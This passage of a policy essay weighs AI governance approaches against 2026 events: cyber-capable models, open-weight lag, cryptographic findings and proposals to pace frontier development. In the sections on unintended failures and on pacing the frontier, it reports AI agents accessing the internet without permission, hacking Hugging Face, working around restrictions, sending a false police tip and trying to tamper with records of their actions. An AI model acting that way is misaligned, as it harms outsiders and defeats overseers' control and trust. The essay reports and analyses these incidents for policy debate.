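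Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. According to the technology site VKTR, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The ability was a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and working unaided. That supports Thompson's claim that dangerous abilities can arise unplanned. But Anthropic noticed the ability before releasing the model, so the case is a better argument for testing than for bans, because a government can't ban a danger that nobody has found yet.

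Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the history of computer security. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but they were used mainly for defense because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing and funded much of the tools' development.

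Narayanan and Kapoor admit that shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders can be painful. When malicious software first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance again, which would put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because Mythos can both find a flaw and turn it into an attack, while turning a fuzzer's finding into an attack has usually taken a skilled person. Finding a flaw also helps defenders only if they can fix it before someone exploits it. The history shows that defenders can win with tools that attackers also have, but the outcome this time depends heavily on who gets the tools first and how fast fixes reach the people who need them.

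### Mythos and the first five months

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 7 that it had seen abilities in Mythos that could reshape cyber security. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not release the model to the public. Willison (2026), a programmer writing on his blog, quoted Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

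By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later set up three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

Defenders' head start was short, as Anthropic had expected. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model deliberately trained to find security flaws. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. That put the arrival of a similar model that anyone could download less than five months after the first defenders got access to Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, called Mythos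 the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and concluded that models like it had now arrived.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US standards agency called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber security, about four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. The gap was wider for long, multi-stage attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 simulated attacks of this kind, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

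The head start may also have been worth less than Anthropic's account suggests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. If so, some attackers could find them too, and Mythos added less to both the danger and the defence.

### Whether patching kept up

A flaw that Mythos finds remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the 10,000 discoveries measure the work remaining as much as the progress made. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the firm Immunefi, said that AI had made finding weaknesses cheap, "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

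Repairs can even help attackers until users install them. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can read a repair before users receive the update containing it. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker can respond by shipping updates faster, but a hospital often can't update its systems as quickly because it may first have to check that an update won't disrupt a scanner or a records system.

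Attackers can use AI without organisational change, but many defenders cannot, which is a serious difficulty for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence that institutions change slowly suggests that the organisations they worry about most will be slow to protect themselves. The same model may therefore help defenders more than attackers at Google, which can scan and repair its own code, but help attackers more at a small-town water company.

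Keeping models away from the public can also hamper defenders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an example from an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. When Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, was dealing with a cyberattack, it tried to get help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used one of Z.ai's open-weight models instead.

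### How far behind open-weight models are

A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, close a user's account and give defenders early access. These measures no longer keep a capability from criminals once an equally capable open-weight model exists, because they can run private copies without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long defenders can use a new capability before ordinary criminals can use it freely.

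The newest measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is from December 3. The best open-weight model was then the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a publicly available closed model had first reached its score on an index of general ability 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

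Tests of cyber security alone mostly give a longer lag for open-weight models. The table adds results from three such tests: one by Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; one by the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026); and one by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It also includes an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

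| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber security | About 4 months |

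Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may make the lag look shorter than it is. The AI Security Institute, however, thought its own tests might slightly underestimate open models because it had not tuned the models for the tasks.

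Whether a few months is enough depends on how long a fix takes to reach users. Suppose defenders find a flaw after one month, the software's maker takes two months to fix it, and a hospital takes six more to install the fix. The hospital's software then has the flaw until nine months have passed. Criminals have two and a half months to exploit it if open-weight models are six and a half months behind, and six months if the models are three months behind. Shortening the hospital's delay by a month would help as much as lengthening the models' lag by a month.

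The lag only approximates this window. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, but companies may have had similar models privately before then, and they can lengthen the window by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did. Hardware requirements also give defenders some extra time. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, an earlier version, needs at least 64 specialised chips, and the best open-weight model that fits on a single server is considerably weaker. But criminals can rent chips, and a hostile government might build or steal a capable model without waiting for an open-weight one.

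Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. The companies called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

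### Weaknesses in cryptography

Advances in mathematics can also be dangerous long before they spread through the economy. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on, while testing models they had not released. These flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before AI found them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

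As far as anyone has disclosed, the two companies found these weaknesses before any attacker did, though an intelligence agency that had found them earlier would have kept quiet. The companies told the US government promptly but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how much of the defenders' time has passed.

Replacing cryptography takes much longer than repairing a browser, because every system that relies on the old mathematics has to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If two rich companies that know exactly what the problem is need up to seven months, many banks, governments and makers of connected devices will probably need years. The new standards also can't protect encrypted messages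 that someone has already intercepted and stored.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected, so defenders learned of the weakness before it could hurt anyone. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in July, responded that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new standards. Defenders were lucky that cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, because that work now helps against AI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, but the next dangerous discovery may be in a field where nobody has spent years preparing a replacement.

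The discovery also raises the question of whether governments should try to keep such knowledge from spreading. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it, and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is plausible if rivals are only months behind. A pause would help only if it also delayed rivals, or if defenders needed time to act on what the companies had already found.

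### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's own investigation, they relied mostly on older methods, unlike the AI-driven attack that the August letter had predicted.

Dir.bg's *Фалшив AI инструмент помогнал за рекордната кражба от Binance* gives a timeline of the record theft from Binance. In June an employee who wanted to try an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a fake version of a common program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the thieves had learned which employees worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. They approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent a test assignment containing malicious code. In October they used that engineer's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools,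 which helped them reach colleagues' computers and finally the wallets. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, and North Korea denied involvement.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the internal AI tool was the only new element. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Segal lists steps that needed no language model, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused passwords and the overly broad permissions. Thieves had been able to use all of these for years. Binance had more than four months between the first break-in and the theft. It repaired the first computer, but the thieves still had what they had learned about its staff.

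Restricting access to advanced models would probably not have prevented this theft. Ordinary precautions might have, especially least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI systems and which also applies to the engineers' computers. But the case fits poorly with their expectation that companies will control AI carefully because carelessness is expensive. Binance had billions of dollars at stake and still ran an internal AI tool that thieves could use to move from one computer to another. The thieves did use it, so in that respect the harm depended on adoption.

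### Screening DNA or restricting models

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker who has the information to make a biological weapon still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills. They want governments to intervene at these later stages, for example by requiring better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. A company that screens its orders can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, and screening still works after a capable open-weight model comes out.

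The case for restricting models is that screening has gaps too. An attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen, and AI might help with the practical skills that Narayanan and Kapoor count on as a barrier. A failure would also be harder to repair than a software flaw, because vaccines take time to reach people. Restrictions may hinder defenders less here than in cybersecurity, since far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous viruses than need help finding bugs. But they would be much less effective once an open-weight model caught up. Screening therefore seems the better long-term defence, though restrictions on models could be worth having during the months it takes to improve screening.

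### Failures without an attacker

AI systems have also caused harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, which Fortune reported that month, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

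Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had already gone further, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

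Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing and market pressure to keep badly controlled systems from wide use. In one sense these incidents fit that expectation, because they were discovered during testing or inside the companies, did little damage by most accounts, and led to stricter controls. The new controls are also the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend: less access, closer monitoring and a way to stop the system.

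But a failure caught before wide use can already have harmed someone. The tests themselves exposed outsiders, Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, to the risk. Market pressure could do little to prevent this, because customers can't refuse to buy a model that is still in training, and they may never hear about its failures unless the company chooses to publish them. Cutting off internet access was an obvious precaution, but the companies did it only after their models had misused that access. These incidents are also a poor guide to how a company would cope with a deceptive system that passed every test, because these models made mistakes that people could eventually see.

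## What each view would have governments do

People who hold the superintelligence view want governments to make AI companies take precautions, and to slow development when the precautions lag behind. Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments mostly let development continue and concentrate on making society harder to damage.

### Preparing society to absorb harm

Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology. Suppose a company develops an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Under *risk analysis*, a regulator estimates the likely harms and benefits before deciding whether to allow the model's release. Under *precaution*, the regulator forbids the release until the company shows that the model is safe. Under *liability*, the company may release the model, but a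 hospital can sue if someone uses it to attack the hospital's computers. Under *resilience*, the government helps the hospital fix its software quickly and keep treating patients if its computers fail.

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because a system's risks are so hard to identify before people use it. They think liability works better but has gaps. For example, a hospital might never learn which model its attacker used, and fear of lawsuits might discourage useful products. Like precaution, resilience requires action before anything goes wrong, but regulators don't have to guess which model will cause the harm.

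Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and admit that one of them could backfire.

| Group | Examples | Effect if superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Helpful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research funding, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government | Helpful |
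| Warnings and direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to use AI | Helpful |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open-weight releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make a superintelligence harder to control |

They recommend that governments cautiously pursue the last group too, for now, and get better at changing course if AI develops differently than they expect. They also want governments to pay for better evidence. Researchers know surprisingly little about how criminals use AI, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists chose to cover.

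In their reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the programme would need legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get warnings to schools, hospitals and small businesses. They concede that the US federal government is not known for doing such things well. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

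### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations already publish the code, data and methods they use to build capable models, and any large government can afford to train one. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments could watch the data centres where companies train models, but they would have to watch more of them as training got cheaper.

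They also think nonproliferation would make failures worse. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise expose every product that relied on it. If only a few companies could build the best models, only their employees would have the access that much safety research requires. And a country that had counted on keeping a capability scarce might have few other defences when someone stole or leaked it.

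In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander asks whether a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily in a world with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He is right that a few companies are easier to supervise than thousands. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what happens when supervision fails, and a concentrated industry could be more dangerous when it does.

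Their reply to Thompson lists three features of an *extraordinary* intervention. It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate but nobody has demonstrated. It falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They think an intervention needs a stronger case the more of these features it has.

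By this test, some proposals for controlling AI are less extraordinary than they sound. If Congress banned companies from training models they could not contain, the law would be precautionary, but so is requiring approval for new medicines. Congress would have followed the normal process, and a company whose model escaped would be directly responsible for the harm. The second mark is a good objection to restrictions meant to prevent misuse, but it hardly applies to those meant to prevent loss of control.

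Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of an extraordinary intervention is nuclear nonproliferation, which has required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Countries could partly enforce it because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no such physical bottleneck and that hostile governments can match the leading models within months. They add that countries had to build the nuclear system only once, whereas each new digital technology could prompt another round of restrictions.

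Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, but think they do little to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, who can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one. Chips may also limit AI development less than they seem to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent progress, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Claude models needed.

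Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the American campaign against encryption. The federal government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed mandatory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The case shows how badly a government can misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. But officials mainly feared that criminals would communicate in secret, a harm society could survive and learn from.

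### Proposals to slow the frontier

Much of the pressure to slow AI development now comes from people who work on it. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison reports that its 1,324 signatories from leading AI companies included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter did not yet ask anyone to use such tools to slow development. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague.

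The signatories want government help because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals, who would build the dangerous systems anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might prefer that everyone take more care but none can safely do so alone.

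In September, Amodei (2026) gave his own reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Since then, he writes, AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models have hacked Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate tests of their hacking skills. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

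On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to the most advanced developers, who would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers would examine each model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop models from passing certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

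The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would let about four to six generations of AI a year help build their successors. It would limit the number of generations but not how much each improves on the last, so much would depend on the capability limits, for which Amodei proposes no figures. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Also on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing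 among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay within the agreed limit while its models became much more dangerous.

Some politicians want an outright ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself and make developers criminally liable when their systems break the law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and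 the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the appeal when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so a lasting ban would need a treaty. The AI Futures Project has published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and added tentative domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, and a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to start developing ways to check compliance now, as well as procedures for pausing particular AI research in a data centre. They expect an intelligence explosion to move too fast for governments to start preparing once it has begun.

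### Capture and overreach

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The term usually means that companies have bent regulation to serve their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

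Amodei's plan only partly fits the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would probably ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposes both. Small rivals would also be exempt. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework Anthropic published earlier in 2026. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Still, such rules could discourage a rich newcomer, and a coordinated slowdown would spare the leading companies some expensive competition.

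Amodei agrees with Karpf that self-regulation is not enough. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei argues that rules must be compulsory, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

Compulsory rules give officials power that they could abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demands for control to grow as models improve. They ask supporters of restrictions to say now where they would stop, for example whether they would require official approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers could travel. Amodei compares his plan to the regulation of aircraft and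 medicines, which governments have managed without taking control of all research. But aviation regulators have a good idea of what makes an aeroplane safe, and nobody yet has a comparable standard for advanced AI.

### The cost of being wrong

Governments have to choose a programme before they know which view is right. The table shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of each programme under each view.

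| | AI remains a normal technology | Superintelligence arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| **Resilience** | Society limits most harms, and many people share the benefits and control of AI | *Cost of being wrong:* dangerous AI is in many hands, and people may permanently lose control |
| **Restriction or slowing** | *Cost of being wrong:* slower medical and economic progress, weaker defenders, and power concentrated in a few companies and agencies | Researchers gain time to make AI safe, if rivals slow down too and the controls hold |

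Restricting AI too much seems easier to undo than restricting it too little, since a legislature can repeal a licensing law but nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. This is the main reason to restrict AI even if superintelligence is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions could cause disasters too, for instance by leaving defenders without good AI when attackers steal some. Restrictions could also concentrate power, which can be hard to reverse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which favours restraint, accepts that such trade-offs can count against particular measures even while a serious risk of misalignment remains.

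If people will need decades to make good use of AI, as the normal-technology view holds, delaying the next model by a few months should do the economy little harm, because hospitals and firms could go on adopting the models they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are therefore much stronger against bans on open-weight models than against a waiting period inside AI companies, which would leave customers and defenders with the same tools as before.

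### Whether compromise can work

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can compromise between the two programmes. Keeping AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the risks they expect from normal technology, such as monopoly. Spreading AI widely would reduce those risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A policy halfway between the two could have the disadvantages of both.

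The two views do conflict, but over fewer measures than the argument suggests. Incident reports, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers are useful whichever view is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves. So are faster software repairs and better screening of DNA orders. The framework Anthropic published earlier in 2026 combined the power to block dangerous models with spending on defences against biological and cyber attacks, so a government could evidently pursue much of both programmes at once.

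Open-weight models are the hardest case. Alexander calls it a strawman to suggest that his side would ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone. He expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and says most proposed safety rules have included exemptions for open-source projects. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But open-weight models are only three to seven months behind closed ones by most measures. If governments held the leading companies at some level of capability for a year, open-weight developers would probably reach that level within that year. Governments would then have to restrict the open models too or accept that the limit no longer kept the capability from anyone.

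Another compromise is to prepare restrictions without imposing them yet. *Radical Optionality* argues for building government capacity now, because transformative AI may arrive within ten years and nobody knows what governing it will require. Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to prepare measures and activate them as evidence emerges. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course.

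The drawback is that somebody has to decide when to act. Officials who wait for clear proof that AI is improving itself dangerously may act too late, but letting them act on suspicion would give them the open-ended powers that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Legislators could reduce both problems by writing the conditions into law, for example by requiring a waiting period once the measured rate of AI progress passes a set level. Measuring that rate would require figures from inside the companies, so reporting rules would have to come first.

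### Whether probabilities should guide the choice

People who favour restrictions often argue from the probability of a catastrophe. Khanna publicly asked Amodei for his "P(doom)", the usual name for such an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think these numbers should not guide policy. Forecasters have no past catastrophes to count, and no precise model of AI risk like the rules that let a poker player calculate the odds, so their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by a factor of ten or more.

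Recent estimates by well-informed people show how hard they are to use:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, but considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.
- The researcher Ege Erdil gives a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. The figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.
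- Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

Nobody can average these figures, because Hubinger's is about extinction while the others are about capabilities. A government would also need to know how likely superintelligent AI is to cause a disaster, and it can't infer that from Erdil and Patel's dates. Patel's change of mind was a reasonable response to AI's advances in mathematics, but a law that depended on one person's estimate would have needed rewriting within the year.

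Alexander replies that other risks have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war less speculative than AI catastrophe. Yet on the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. He also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, which nobody can model precisely either.

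Alexander's other example is COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan and people who doubted the worst forecasts because the world rarely changes so fast. Waiting for certainty would have been a mistake. Alexander admits that other scares came to nothing, but he objects to treating great uncertainty as a reason to act as if AI were certainly safe.

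A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to let a company train its next model. If it says yes because nobody can give a reliable number, it is acting as though the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this problem by preferring measures that help in every future, but their cautious support for open-weight releases is an exception. They admit that such releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, so the recommendation makes sense only if they think a superintelligence is unlikely.

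Whether restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much risk they would remove as well as on how likely a catastrophe is. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without restrictions, *q* the share of that risk that restrictions would remove, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the restrictions. Restrictions are worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose *L* is 100 times *C*. If restrictions removed half the risk, they would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above 2%. If they removed only a twentieth, *p* would have to be above 20%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation makes catastrophes more likely, *q* is negative for that policy and no value of *p* could justify it.

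The ratio of 100 is invented, and people who count all future generations would choose a far larger one. But the calculation suggests that governments should argue less about the probability of doom and more about whether a particular restriction would work, which they can partly test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander asks whether the measures they support against discrimination by AI would pass that test. Most regulation rests on some disputed judgement, so the principle seems too strict to use as a veto. It works better as a reason to make legislators debate restrictions publicly and regularly decide whether to renew them.

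### What both sides signed

In their joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, the two sides agreed that people should not give current AI autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models both during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. They also agreed that governments need more technical expertise, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

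The statement's forecasts have aged less well than its policies.

| Expectation in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match experts on all the leading benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be unable to work alone for long periods | Doubtful: METR puts the longest time horizon at 27 hours |
| Until strong AGI arrives, automating parts of AI research will not speed it up dramatically | In dispute: METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed |
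| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Already wrong in mathematics |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Holding so far |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open |

The forecast about science proved wrong more than two years early. Both sides, including people who expected superintelligence within a decade, had underestimated how soon AI would produce major discoveries. Mathematics is not an experimental science, though, and AI may still need people to run laboratories and clinical trials. The failed forecast is a reason to put the agreed measures in place sooner than the signatories had thought necessary, but it doesn't show that strong AGI has arrived, since AI still struggles with open-ended research.

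Their most urgent point of agreement is now that rapid progress should not happen in secret. They wanted the public to learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some figures on how much of their research AI does. But they choose what to measure and when to publish it, and Anthropic kept key evidence out of METR's October report.

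## How policy tools have kept pace so far

Some measures that both sides backed in their joint statement, such as safety disclosures and whistleblower protection, are already law in a few places. Governments have also tried export rules, lawsuits and voluntary accords. People who hold the superintelligence view expect AI to advance too fast for any of these to keep up, and there is now enough evidence to begin testing that prediction. So far, preparing to enforce a rule has often taken longer than writing it.

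### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. Negotiation took most of that time, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to agree to the text. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, with heavy duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and so fit no single category. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, 19 months after the proposal, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models.

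A new kind of product exposed a gap in the draft Act before it became law, a clear case of the pacing problem. But because the negotiations were slow, legislators could fill the gap in the draft, whereas they would have had to amend the Act if it had passed in a year.

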